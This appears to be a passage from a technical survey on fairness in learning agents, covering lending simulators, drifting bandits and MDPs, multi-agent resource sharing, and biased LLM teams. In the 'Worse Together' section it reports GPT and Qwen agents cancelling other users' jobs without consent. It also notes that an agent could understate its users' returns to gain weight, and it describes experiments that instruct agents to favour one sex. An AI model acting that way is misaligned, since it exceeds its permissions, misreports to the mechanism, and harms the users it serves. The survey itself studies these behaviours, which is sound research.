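A prediction can also change the outcomes that a fairness test relies on. Suppose a hospital predicts which patients will be readmitted and gives them extra care. In each of two groups, 100 people would be readmitted without extra care, and the model identifies 80 of them. The care prevents 60 readmissions in group A and 20 in group B. Among the people who are still readmitted, the model had identified 20 of 40 in group A and 60 of 80 in group B, so it now fails equality of opportunity. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) recommends basing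 the test on what would have happened without the intervention, which gives 80% for both groups. This describes the predictions correctly but does not show that the care helped group A much more.

Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, propose using such reactions to resolve conflicts between fairness criteria. Suppose a bank approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups. If 80% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, then 94% of approved applicants in group A repay, but only 80% in group B. With imperfect predictions, the bank can't equalise all three rates while the groups' underlying repayment rates differ. Somerstep and colleagues would therefore steer the population until that difference disappears. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that such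 reforms implicitly rely on treating the groups differently, and sets out what that treatment involves. People who object to giving groups different incentives would therefore object to this method, even if they support its goal.

### A lender whose applicants react

Eutopia, the simulator of Palit and colleagues, tests whether a lender does better by taking reactions into account. It has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on an American income dataset in which the men are wealthier on average. Each person has a fixed chance of default, between 5% and 25%, with the same range for both groups. Every step works as follows:

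1. People decide whether to apply. They apply more often if their group is wealthier than average, and each approval briefly raises applications from the borrower's group.
2. The bank approves or refuses each application. The average loan is about $30,000.
3. If the borrower repays, the bank earns 18% of the loan and the borrower gains 17%. If the borrower defaults, the bank loses the loan, but the borrower's wealth stays the same.
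4. The new wealth and the approvals affect who applies next.

Even when the bank treats everyone alike by approving every application, men's wealth grows about ten times as fast as women's, because the wealthier group applies more and each loan adds to its wealth.

Palit and colleagues combined profit with six fairness objectives. Three concern the groups' average wealth, and the other three their approval rates among creditworthy applicants, as in equality of opportunity. In each set, one objective maximises the sum of the two groups' figures, one maximises the lower figure, and one penalises the gap. They compared an ordinary learner, which adjusted its policy as if the population were fixed, with a performative learner, which also calculated how its policy would change later wealth and applications. Both trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 steps and continued learning through 3,000 more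 in deployment. The table gives averages over ten runs, with standard deviations for the gaps. Wealth and profit are in units of $1,000.

| Objective, added to profit | Wealth gap, ordinary learner | Wealth gap, performative learner | Profit, performative learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth: penalise the gap | 745 ± 1,288 | 46.5 ± 82.1 | 4.9 million |
| Wealth: raise the lower figure | 3,190 ± 69 | 3,082 ± 27 | 1.3 million |
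| Wealth: raise the sum | 3,170 ± 83 | 1,956 ± 1,013 | 4.7 million |
| Opportunity: penalise the gap | 3,155 ± 104 | 1,087 ± 332 | 7.4 million |
| Opportunity: raise the lower figure | 3,177 ± 55 | 208 ± 1,329 | 6.7 million |
| Opportunity: raise the sum | 3,116 ± 136 | 535 ± 1,187 | 6.8 million |
| None (profit only) | 3,138 ± 126 | 1,181 ± 110 | 7.5 million |

The ordinary learner approved nearly everyone under every objective except the wealth-gap penalty, and never earned more than about 1.1 million. Palit and colleagues conclude that a lender should model reactions and penalise the wealth gap, which reduced the final gap from 1,181 to 46.5 at the cost of a third of the profit. The gap still grew from its initial 13.2, but each group's average wealth rose by roughly 750.

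Equality of opportunity failed because it doesn't account for who applies. With a penalty on the gap in approval rates, the performative learner approved 65% of applications from each group, but men eventually filed four times as many as women. The share of women who received a loan in each episode peaked at 5 to 7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the share for men rose to 12%. About a fifth of the women and a quarter of the men never got a loan. With the wealth-gap penalty, both groups kept applying at similar rates, and only 1% of each never got a loan.

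Maximising the poorer group's wealth produced one of the largest gaps, this time in favour of women. The learner first favoured women, who were poorer. By the time women had overtaken men, it was approving nearly everyone, so it had few extra loans to offer men, while women applied more and more.

### How much Eutopia shows

The wealth-gap penalty's result, the best in the table, depends on a fairness weight that Palit and colleagues fixed at 1.87. The other five objectives used a weight that rose automatically when the learner missed its fairness target and fell when it met the target. With an automatic weight, the wealth-gap penalty left a gap of 72 ± 298 and a profit of only 1.3 million. Fairness then cost more than four fifths of the maximum profit, compared with a third under the fixed weight. Palit and colleagues don't report how the other objectives perform with a fixed weight.

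Averaging the gaps also hides differences between runs. A run in which men finish ahead cancels out one in which women do, which is why an average gap of 208 can have a standard deviation of 1,329. For the wealth-gap penalty with an automatic weight, the average gap is 72, but it is 252 if the direction of each run's gap is ignored. Palit and colleagues don't give the second kind of average for the 46.5 result, but its standard deviation of 82 suggests that women finished ahead in some runs.

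It isn't clear that the lender needs to model reactions at all. Soft Actor-Critic, a second ordinary learner, ended with a gap of 8 and a profit of 5.3 million under the wealth-gap penalty, better than the performative learner on both measures. Palit and colleagues set it aside because it learned much the same score cutoff whatever its objective, and it left gaps above 1,000 under the other five objectives. That is a fair reason not to use it to compare objectives, but its results under the objective they recommend undermine their claim that performative learning is necessary.

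The performative learner also had an advantage over a bank, because it calculated people's reactions with an averaged version of the simulator's own rules, while a bank would have to estimate those reactions. With an automatic weight, the average size of the gap rose from 252 to 1,201 when Palit and colleagues doubled the strength of the reactions, and the learner controlled the gap in only some runs.

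Finally, lending more to close the gap can't hurt borrowers in Eutopia, because the simulator is built so that a default never lowers anyone's wealth. In the one-step lending model, by contrast, a default could leave a group worse off than before. If a default cost borrowers more than 51% of the loan, loans to the riskiest people in Eutopia would lower their wealth on average. The simulator gives good reason to count applications as well as approvals, but it can't show that a real bank should lend more to close a wealth gap.

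### Limits on drift

Exogenous drift, such as a recession, would happen whatever the bank did. Because the best policy keeps changing, researchers compare the agent with the best policy for each episode's conditions rather than with one fixed policy. The total difference between what the two earn is the agent's dynamic regret. If conditions could change without limit, old data might be useless, and *Bandits in Flux* (2026) notes that no worst-case bound on dynamic regret is possible without further assumptions.

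The usual assumption is a variation budget, a limit on the total change over the whole run. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define one budget for rewards and one for transitions. For each step of an episode, they take the largest change in any state and action since the previous episode, then add up these changes. Suppose each episode has one step, and the chance of repayment at a score of 700 falls from 90% to 80%. The chance of the score moving up falls by 0.1 and the chance of it moving down rises by 0.1, which uses 0.2 of the transition budget whether the fall takes a day or ten years. A full recovery uses another 0.2.

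### A fair bandit with drifting rewards

FairBandits permanently drops the classes of applicant it has found to be worse, but if rewards drift, one of them may later become the best. A.R and Dukkipati (2020), in *A Regret Bound for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, adapted the method to slow drift and called the result FAIR-UCBe. It still aims never to give a worse arm a higher probability than a better one. In a run of T rounds, each arm's average reward may change by less than T^(−κ) per round, where the agent knows κ. This is a limit on every single change, and therefore stricter than a total budget. In each round, the algorithm takes these steps:

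1. It estimates each arm's reward from recent observations only, and widens the confidence interval to allow for drift since then.
2. As in FairBandits, it usually gives equal chances to the arm whose interval reaches highest and all those linked to it by overlaps.
3. With probability T^(−α/2), it picks from all the arms instead, so that it notices if a rejected one has improved. The faster the drift, the smaller α must be, and the more often this happens.

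With k arms, the algorithm's dynamic regret is at most proportional to k^(3/2) T^(1−α/2), ignoring logarithms. This bound is smaller than T, and so rules out losing everything in every round, only when T is larger than about k^(3/α). With almost no drift, α can be close to 1, and the requirement is k³ rounds, as for FairBandits. If κ = 1, an arm's average can change by at most 1/T per round, and α must be below ½:

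| Arms | Rounds needed with almost no drift | Rounds needed with κ = 1, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The fairness guarantee is weaker than it looks for runs of realistic length. With κ = 1, the permitted settings ensure fairness throughout the run with a probability of at most about 88% for a million rounds and about 65% for 10,000. The drift limit also excludes most recessions. In a run of a million rounds, a fall in the repayment rate from 90% to 80% would have to take at least 100,000 rounds. Like FairBandits, FAIR-UCBe ignores the effect of loans on future applicants.

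### A fixed model in a changing population

If the bank doesn't retrain its model, it can limit the damage in advance, provided it knows how far the population might shift. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, prove bounds of the form

gap after the shift ≤ gap before the shift + L · B

where B lists the largest possible shift in each group and L lists how fast each group's shift can increase the gap. For example, suppose a bank approves everyone with a score of at least 700, and the approval rates of two groups differ by one percentage point. If at most 5% of group A's distribution of scores shifts, and at most 2% of group B's, then the approval rates can move by at most five and two points. The gap can't exceed eight points.

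The bound makes no assumption about what causes the shift, so it holds whether the cause is a recession or people reacting to the bank. But somebody has to choose B before knowing what will happen. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with US census data, showing that a classifier trained on a state's 2014 data could predict income less accurately and less equally between groups when reused in 2018. Their guarantee is for a fixed policy, so it doesn't cover an agent that responds to the shift by learning.

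### When the market moves and the model doesn't

Field evidence on drift is rare. *Fairness Drift* (Meng Liu, 2026) studies property valuations in Cook County, Illinois, which determine each owner's share of property tax. The county had long valued cheap homes at a higher fraction of their market price than expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid tax at a higher effective rate. It then replaced its simple regressions and undocumented manual adjustments with a machine-learning system and better data. The new system reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. The county revalues each area only every three years, so official values stay largely fixed between revaluations while market prices change.

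Liu measured unfairness by the slope of the log valuation ratio against log price. A slope of zero means that cheap and expensive homes are valued at the same fraction of their price. In the southern suburbs, the slope was −0.46 in 2017, so a home that sold for twice as much as another was valued at a 27% lower fraction of its price. While the 2017 valuations were still in force, prices rose faster in cheap neighbourhoods, which moved the slope to −0.38 and reduced the difference to 23%. A home valued at $120,000 when it is worth $100,000 is overvalued by 20%, but if its price rises to $150,000, the same valuation is 20% too low.

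The new system had very different effects in the three areas. In Chicago, it roughly halved the slope from −0.43, and the average error fell from 40% to 28%. In the northern suburbs, valuations were already fairly accurate and the slope hardly changed. In the southern suburbs, the effect on the slope was −0.01, with a standard error of 0.03. Changes in market prices had already reduced the slope there, but prices then stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest. The new values were based on the prices reached before the stall, so they were too high in those neighbourhoods. In Chicago, similar neighbourhoods kept getting more expensive, and the same system undervalued them.

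This is good evidence that fairness can change while a model's outputs stay fixed, because sale prices provide an independent check. The evidence about the system is weaker. Liu's preferred tests give p-values of 0.03 and 0.08 for the Chicago effect, depending on the specification, and the reform changed the model, the data and the review process together. Chicago's 2021 values also included an extra correction designed to prevent this kind of unfairness. The valuation system is a prediction model that the county updates on a schedule, so the study doesn't test an agent that plans ahead or learns from each decision.

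### Many states, changing rules and fairness

No published algorithm seems to guarantee fairness while learning in an MDP with many states whose rules change over time. Algorithms for such environments do exist, but their guarantees are about reward. RestartQ-UCB, which Nonaka and colleagues describe and modify, forgets everything it has learned at scheduled times and starts again. With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps, a total budget Δ and T steps overall, its dynamic regret is at most proportional to

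(SAΔ)^(1/3) H T^(2/3)

ignoring logarithms. Each restart sends the agent back to exploring, so a new set of applicants bears the cost of its mistakes. Nonaka and colleagues reduced dynamic regret by up to 91% in simulations by keeping some of the old knowledge and restarting only when rewards fell.

In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) address sudden changes at unknown times. Their method sets aside some episodes in which the agent acts at random, and restarts learning when their results show that rewards or transitions have changed. Its regret nearly matches the best that any algorithm could achieve. They also found an error in the proof for MASTER, an earlier algorithm with similar aims, and calculated that MASTER's change detector could not go off before about 10¹⁹ episodes. DARLING can detect a change only in states the agent still visits, so if refusals have stopped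 a group from applying, the bank won't find out that the group's repayment rate has improved.

The closest results to a fairness guarantee come from constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a second quantity, called utility, above a limit. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) allows rewards, utilities and transitions all to drift, and bounds dynamic regret and constraint violations in terms of the variation budget. The demographic parity constraint of Wen and colleagues can be written in this form, with the difference between the groups' average benefits as the expected total. Keeping that difference between −ε and ε takes two constraints, but the 2023 algorithm is formulated for one, so the proof would still need to be extended. This approach also assumes that people stay in the same group, whereas *Fairness-Aware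 Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* lets membership change over time, as when a job applicant is older on reapplying. Nash welfare and the Long-term Benefit Rate don't fit the constrained MDP form, because neither is a simple sum over decisions.

Such a guarantee would still weaken as conditions changed. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a known impossibility result. If rewards and constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can make both its average regret and its average constraint violation shrink to zero, where regret is measured against the best fixed policy that meets the constraints on average. The paper's algorithms keep total regret and total violation over T episodes to about √T + C, where C measures how much conditions change, and later compliance can't cancel earlier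 violations. But if C grows in proportion to T, this bound permits a violation of constant size in every episode. In one of the two settings in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022), the agent must also know in advance how much the constraint and the transitions can change between restarts.

| Result | Many states | Keeps learning | Change allowed | Guarantee |
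|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR-UCBe (A.R and Dukkipati) | No | Yes | Slow, with a known limit per round | Fairness of each choice, and regret |
| Chen and colleagues | No sequence of states | No | Any shift within a known limit | Largest possible gap between groups |
| RestartQ-UCB (Nonaka and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Within a known total budget | Regret only |
| DARLING (Gerogiannis and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Sudden, at unknown times | Regret only |
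| *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* | Yes | Yes | Within a total budget | Regret and one constraint, which might express fairness |

Even an algorithm that filled the gap in this table might not handle a population that reacts to its policy. Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best policy for the conditions it faces, even if the agent caused those conditions. In the earlier example, the bank that lent only to returning borrowers earned 0.50 on every loan, and any other policy would have earned the same under those conditions. The bank's dynamic regret is therefore zero, although it would earn 0.525 if it let newcomers in.

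## Fairness among several learning agents

A bank's environment can also change because other banks are learning. Suppose 100 people from one group apply to a bank that can't tell them apart. Eighty have a 90% chance of repaying and 20 have a 50% chance, so the group's repayment rate is 82%, above the bank's break-even point of 80%. A rival bank then learns to recognise good borrowers and wins 40 of them. The repayment rate among the remaining 60 is 77%, so the first bank stops lending to the group, although nobody in it has become less likely to repay. The people it refuses turn to the rival, whose data then change too.

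For agent 1, the chance of each next state depends on what agent 2 does:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

summed over agent 2's actions. The full transition table P can stay fixed while P₁ changes every time agent 2 updates its policy. Proofs for a single learner in a fixed MDP therefore don't cover either agent, and proofs for drifting environments apply only if the other agent learns slowly enough.

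Unfairness can arise between the agents when they, or the users they work for, get unequal shares of something they all need, such as machine time. The agents can also together harm outsiders, as when every bank refuses the same people.

### One controller for all agents

If a single controller chooses everyone's actions, P stays fixed and the problem of changing environments disappears. Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, used such a controller to divide resources among the work cells of a simulated factory. Each cell is an agent with its own expected discounted return vᵢ. The controller maximises

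min(v₁, …, vₙ) + (ε/n)(v₁ + … + vₙ)

where ε is a very small positive number. This is regularised maximin fairness. The lowest return decides almost everything, and the second term breaks the ties that plain maximin leaves.

A linear programme over discounted frequencies finds the best policy, and Wen and colleagues later used a similar one for demographic parity. But the programme needs a constraint for every joint state, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of cells. Zhang and Shah's faster method treats the problem as a game in which a planner picks a policy and an opponent picks the agent whose return counts. The method starts by solving a small version of the game with a few policies and agents, then adds a policy or an agent whenever that would improve either player's result. With four cells and 20 units of resources, an approximate version took 35 seconds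 instead of 22 minutes, and the lowest return of any agent was 4% below the optimum.

| Returns in the four-cell factory | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 117 | 184 | 291 | 444 | 1,036 |
| Each cell keeps its own resources | 180 | 198 | 216 | 235 | 830 |
| Regularised maximin | 251 | 251 | 251 | 251 | 1,002 |

Equality cost 3% of the highest total, and every cell did better than it would have done by refusing to share.

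The controller must observe every cell's state and be given all the transitions and rewards in advance, so the method involves no learning. Splitting the finished policy among independent agents can also reduce each agent's share. If a controller tosses one coin to decide which of two agents uses a machine, each agent gets it half the time. If each agent tosses its own coin, both claim the machine a quarter of the time, and neither claims it another quarter. If the machine stops whenever both claim it, each agent's share falls to a quarter.

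In *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023) let the controller learn the environment. They use the same family of welfare functions as Dütting and colleagues, which ranges from the plain sum to maximin depending on a parameter α. Suppose two jobs compete for a machine, one earning 3 per use and the other 1. Maximising the sum gives the higher-earning job the machine all the time. Nash welfare gives each job half the time, for average earnings of 1.5 and 0.5. Maximin gives the higher-earning job a quarter of the time, so both earn 0.75 on average.

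Welfare scores don't add up step by step as ordinary rewards do, so Ju and colleagues optimise frequencies too. Each agent's expected return is linear in these frequencies, so a computer can solve the problem efficiently even with a curved welfare function. While learning, the controller keeps a range of plausible rewards and transitions and plans optimistically within it.

Over K episodes, the total shortfall in welfare is at most proportional to

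N²H²S√(AK)

for N agents, H steps, S states and A actions, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the welfare function. Doubling the number of agents quadruples this limit, so the same average guarantee takes 16 times as many episodes. If the agents act as well as receive rewards, A counts their joint actions, and ten agents with two actions each have 1,024. The controller must observe the state and every agent's reward after each decision.

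### Agents that share only summaries

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, removed the controller. They measure inequality by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the agents' average rewards divided by their mean. No agent can control this number alone, so each one instead learns from its own "fair-efficient" reward:

(ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

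Here uᵢ is the agent's average reward so far, ū is the mean over all agents, c is the most an agent can earn in one step, and ε is 0.1. The top of the fraction encourages the agents to use the resource, and the bottom penalises an agent for being either above or below the mean. For four agents that share a machine, with c = 1:

| Share of time each agent uses the machine | Coefficient of variation | Agent 1's reward | Agent 4's reward |
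|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 30%, 30%, 30%, 10% | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that uses the machine 40% of the time can raise its reward by giving up some of that time. But if agent 4 can never use the machine more than 10% of the time, all four rewards are higher when the other three also cut their use to 10% and leave the machine idle for most of the day. Jiang and Lu prove that optimal policies waste none of the resource and share it equally, but they assume that the agents can divide it over time in any proportion, which agent 4's limit prevents.

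Each agent has several sub-policies and a top-level policy that chooses among them every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy pursues the agent's own reward, while the others learn distinct behaviours that leave resources to others. After training, agents below the mean, ū, mostly chose the selfish sub-policy. The agents need to share only ū, which they can estimate by "gossip", where each agent repeatedly moves its estimate towards those of its neighbours.

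In a simulation with four agents and one resource, selfish agents used the resource 96% of the time, but the worst-off agent got nothing. Jiang and Lu's fair agents used it 90% of the time, with individual shares between 18% and 28%. In a second simulation, ten agents grew larger and faster with every item they collected. Selfish agents collected between 1 and 202 items each. Fair agents collected between 79 and 94 each, and their total was at least as high.

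In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) judge fairness among users instead of agents, since one agent can serve many users, as a traffic light serves many drivers. They object that the coefficient of variation doesn't guarantee efficiency, and that regularised maximin can be unfair to users above the worst-off. For example, regularised maximin ranks returns of 2, 3 and 12 above returns of 2, 7 and 7, because the lowest return is the same and the total is one unit higher. Their agents maximise a welfare function of all users' expected returns, such as the generalized Gini function.

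Each agent has two neural networks. The self-oriented network learns to serve the agent's own users. The team-oriented network learns to raise overall welfare, and receives as input what the self-oriented network would do and the estimated returns of neighbouring agents' users. Agents start with the self-oriented network and switch completely to the team-oriented one by halfway through training, because an agent must learn to get resources before it can share them. Agents learn only from experience gathered under everyone's current policies, because older data reflect policies the other agents no longer follow.

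During training, the agents also send each other the estimated advantage of each decision for their own users. The welfare function then sets the weights on these advantages. With Gini weights of 1 for the worse-off user and 0.5 for the better-off user, a decision that gives the better-off user 2 extra units and leaves the worse-off user with 1.5 fewer has a weighted advantage of 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent learns to avoid it.

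Zimmer and colleagues prove that welfare converges to within some distance of the optimum. The distance depends partly on how much each agent's actions affect the others, which the estimated advantages don't account for. With nine simulated traffic lights, their method produced the shortest waits, while Jiang and Lu's produced the longest total wait and failed to converge. In a simulated data centre, giving every computer the same fixed bandwidth had the lowest coefficient of variation, but Zimmer and colleagues' method delivered more bandwidth overall. Their method assumes that each user's return depends on only one agent. A driver who crosses several junctions violates this assumption, so the traffic experiment compared waits between junctions instead of between drivers.

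| Method | Who decides | What they must share | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Shah | Controller that knows the environment | All states and rewards | Best policy for the criterion |
| Ju and colleagues | Controller that learns | The state and every agent's reward | Average shortfall shrinks as 1/√K |
| Jiang and Lu | Each agent | The mean reward | Equal shares at the optimum, if agents can divide resources freely |
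| Zimmer and colleagues | Each agent | Users' estimated returns, plus advantages during training | Welfare within some distance of the optimum |

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, suggest that fairness slows down agents that learn by gossip. Over T rounds, their upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) with a Nash welfare goal and as √T without one. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 against 100. These are upper bounds on different measures of regret, so they don't prove that fair learning must be slower. Proofs about optimal policies also don't show how a trained system will behave, so *FairTest* (2026) searches trained systems for unfairness.

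### Agents that work for different users

All of these methods assume that the agents cooperate. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) extends them to agents of different kinds, but still gives every agent the same objective. The agents must also report their returns honestly. Under the Gini function, an agent could increase its users' weight by understating their returns.

People increasingly use language-model agents that each serve one user and share no common objective. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single agent that served everyone. In one of its four environments, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent.

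Most of the results in *Worse Together* concern the group as a whole. The only measure of how evenly users fared covers ten of the 77 scenarios, those in which four researchers shared the computing budget. It is Jain's index:

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)² / (4(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²))

where xᵢ is how much of their goal user i achieved. The index is 1 if all four do equally well and 0.25 if only one achieves anything. For results of 80%, 40%, 0% and 0%, it is 0.45. For a fixed number of users, it ranks outcomes in the same order as the coefficient of variation.

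By this measure, Opus 5 spread outcomes more evenly than Claude Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did. But the index doesn't measure how much users achieve overall, so four users who each achieve 10% of their goals score a perfect 1. Paliskara and colleagues also left out runs in which all four users got nothing.

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had better group results, so a higher total can come at a particular user's expense. Adding a lead agent also raised the total, but the lead was instructed not to aim for equal shares, and in some versions was also told that giving a user nothing was normal. The index covers only the single agent and the teams without a lead, so it doesn't show how much inequality the lead caused.

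*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that when groups chose between roads, average costs were lower in groups that mixed people and language-model agents than in groups of agents alone. But in mixed groups made up mostly of agents, the agents had higher costs than the people. A shared warning had led the agents, which were all similar, to keep avoiding the same road.

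### Several institutions, one applicant pool

Separate agents can each meet a fairness target and still harm the people they choose among. Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement*, studied several universities that admit students from one pool. All applicants prefer the universities in the same order, so the top one chooses first. Each university maximises

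average score of admitted students − λ(a − target)²

where a is the minority's share of its admissions and λ is the weight on fairness. The universities do this afresh every year, without learning or planning ahead.

In the basic version, admissions encourage later applicants:

next share of pool = current share + η × (share of all admissions − current share)

If the minority makes up 25% of applicants and 40% of admissions, and η is 0.5, its share of the next pool is 32.5%. Puranik and colleagues prove that when both groups have the same distribution of scores and η shrinks suitably over time, the pool and every university's admissions converge to the target for any positive λ. If λ is zero, the pool does not change. In simulations where the minority had lower scores on average, the universities needed a larger λ to get close to the target.

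In the "role model" version, only the highest-scoring students at each university influence later applicants. Suppose there are 100 minority and 300 majority applicants with the same distribution of scores, and the top half of each university's intake become role models. The universities admit 10%, 5% and 20% of applicants, as in the paper's simulation, and each goes straight to the target of 40%. The table compares this with one way a coordinator could fill the same places:

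| University | Places | Minority admitted, separate choices | Minority role models | Minority admitted, coordinated | Minority role models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 16 | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 0 of 10 | 8 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 32 | 1 of 40 | 48 | 17 of 40 |
| Total | 140 | 56 | 6 of 70 | 56 | 25 of 70 |

When the universities choose separately, the top one takes the 16 best minority applicants. The minority students at the other two then have lower scores than most of their classmates, so almost none become role models. The minority's share of the next pool falls from 25% to 17%, even though every university meets its target. If the universities coordinate, the share rises to 30%.

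Puranik and colleagues found the same decline in their simulation and proved that the minority can disappear from the pool if too few students count as role models. A central policy that maximised the sum of the universities' objectives brought the pool back close to the target. This policy doesn't aim to increase the number of minority applicants, so the recovery may depend on the settings. Puranik and colleagues warn that the policy's early decisions would be undesirable in practice and say they don't fully understand those decisions.

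Under the coordinated plan in the table, the top university refuses 13 minority applicants who scored higher than its weakest admitted student, which violates a rule against favouring worse applicants. Competing universities might also face accusations of collusion. As another remedy, Puranik and colleagues suggest supporting more students after admission so that more become role models. They had no data on how admissions affect later applications, so the evidence doesn't show which version better describes real applicants.

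### Teams of language models that make one decision

A bank could also have several language models discuss each application. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, tested 20 teams of three models on predicting credit risk or income. The models discussed each case for up to five rounds, usually until they all agreed. The table gives the difference in accuracy between men and women for three of the income teams, each under two forms of discussion:

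| Members' gaps | Team's gap |
|---|---|
| 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 or 0.136 |
| 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 or 0.077 |
| 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 or 0.099 |

Across all comparisons between a team and one of its members, the median change in this gap was a fall of 3% for income and 8% for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit. Madigan and colleagues conclude that a team's bias can't be predicted from its members' biases.

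The individual examples are weaker evidence than they look. The income test used only 488 people, so the margin of error on a single gap is around seven percentage points. Comparing systems on the same people removes some of that error. Percentage changes also exaggerate small gaps, since a rise from 0.5 to 5 points is a tenfold increase.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, deliberately told some team members to favour one sex in borderline cases. The teams predicted which students would fail a course. Wu and colleagues measured the resulting shift as

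(fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate) + (rise in the other group's)

If the instruction lowers women's predicted failure rate from 30% to 20% and raises men's from 30% to 35%, the shift is 0.15.

They compared three designs. One model predicted alone, or an "explainer" first summarised patterns in the data for it. The third design added a conventional statistical model, with a judge that decided whenever the two predictions disagreed. These are the shifts in mathematics when the instruction favoured women:

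| Biased agents | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen 3.6+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor working alone | 0.088 | 0.171 | 0.387 | 0.290 | 0.296 |
| Predictor, with unbiased explainer | 0.165 | 0.076 | 0.476 | 0.125 | 0.183 |
| Predictor and explainer | 0.132 | 0.111 | 0.497 | 0.161 | 0.226 |
| Predictor only, in the third design | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.077 | 0.065 | 0.044 |
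| All three agents, in the third design | 0.103 | 0.090 | 0.366 | 0.083 | 0.143 |
| Sum of biasing those three one at a time | 0.070 | 0.184 | 0.188 | 0.128 | 0.194 |

An unbiased explainer reduced the shift for three of the models and increased it for the other two. The statistical model and judge gave much better protection, cutting the shift from a biased predictor by 74% on average. The predictor could change a decision only when it disagreed with the statistical model and the judge chose the predictor's answer. Much of this protection disappeared when the judge was also biased.

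Wu and colleagues conclude that teams amplify bias beyond the sum of their members' separate effects. Their table clearly supports this only for Gemini 3, where the joint shift was almost double the sum. The joint shift was smaller than the sum for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. For GPT-5.4, the difference was small compared with the uncertainty.

The direction of the bias also mattered. For a predictor working alone, instructions to favour women shifted mathematics results by 0.246 on average, compared with 0.095 for instructions to favour men. In the Portuguese course data, instructions to favour men had the larger effect. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the groups' pass rates, since a model more readily follows a bias that matches the data. A test that instructed a team to favour only one gender could therefore miss most of the team's bias.

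## Agents that change after deployment

A proof that a policy is fair covers only that policy. Even a small change to it can matter, because each changed decision also affects what happens to the person afterwards. Suppose a bank makes ten decisions about each customer, one per round, and its policy gives both groups the same expected number of loans. Engineers then update the policy, and in any situation at most 1% of the new policy's decisions differ from the old one's. A different decision in round one could change all ten of a customer's decisions, one in round two could change nine, and so on. A group's expected number of loans can therefore change by up to 0.01 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 0.55. If one group gains that much and the other loses it, a gap of 1.1 loans opens up. In general, with H rounds and a change of at most ε in each decision,

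increase in the gap ≤ εH(H + 1)

This is a worst case, and most updates would have a much smaller effect. But over 100 rounds, the same 1% change gives a limit of 101 loans on the gap. Nobody can get more than 100 loans, so the old proof no longer restricts the gap.

Agents can change after deployment in several ways. The people in charge may adopt a new standard of fairness, so that a policy that met the old standard fails the new one. The agent may store new memories while its weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, stay fixed. Its weights, tools or procedures may also change. Researchers have proved guarantees for changing standards, but for the other changes they have mostly measured what goes wrong.

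### When the standard of fairness changes

A government might switch an agent's objective from generalized Gini welfare to maximin welfare. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) presents a learner for an extreme version of this problem, in which an adversary may choose a new welfare function at every step. The agent must then either take an exploratory action, from which it learns, or commit to a policy. With high probability, every policy it commits to must achieve welfare within ε of the best possible under the current function. The number of exploratory actions must stay below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs.

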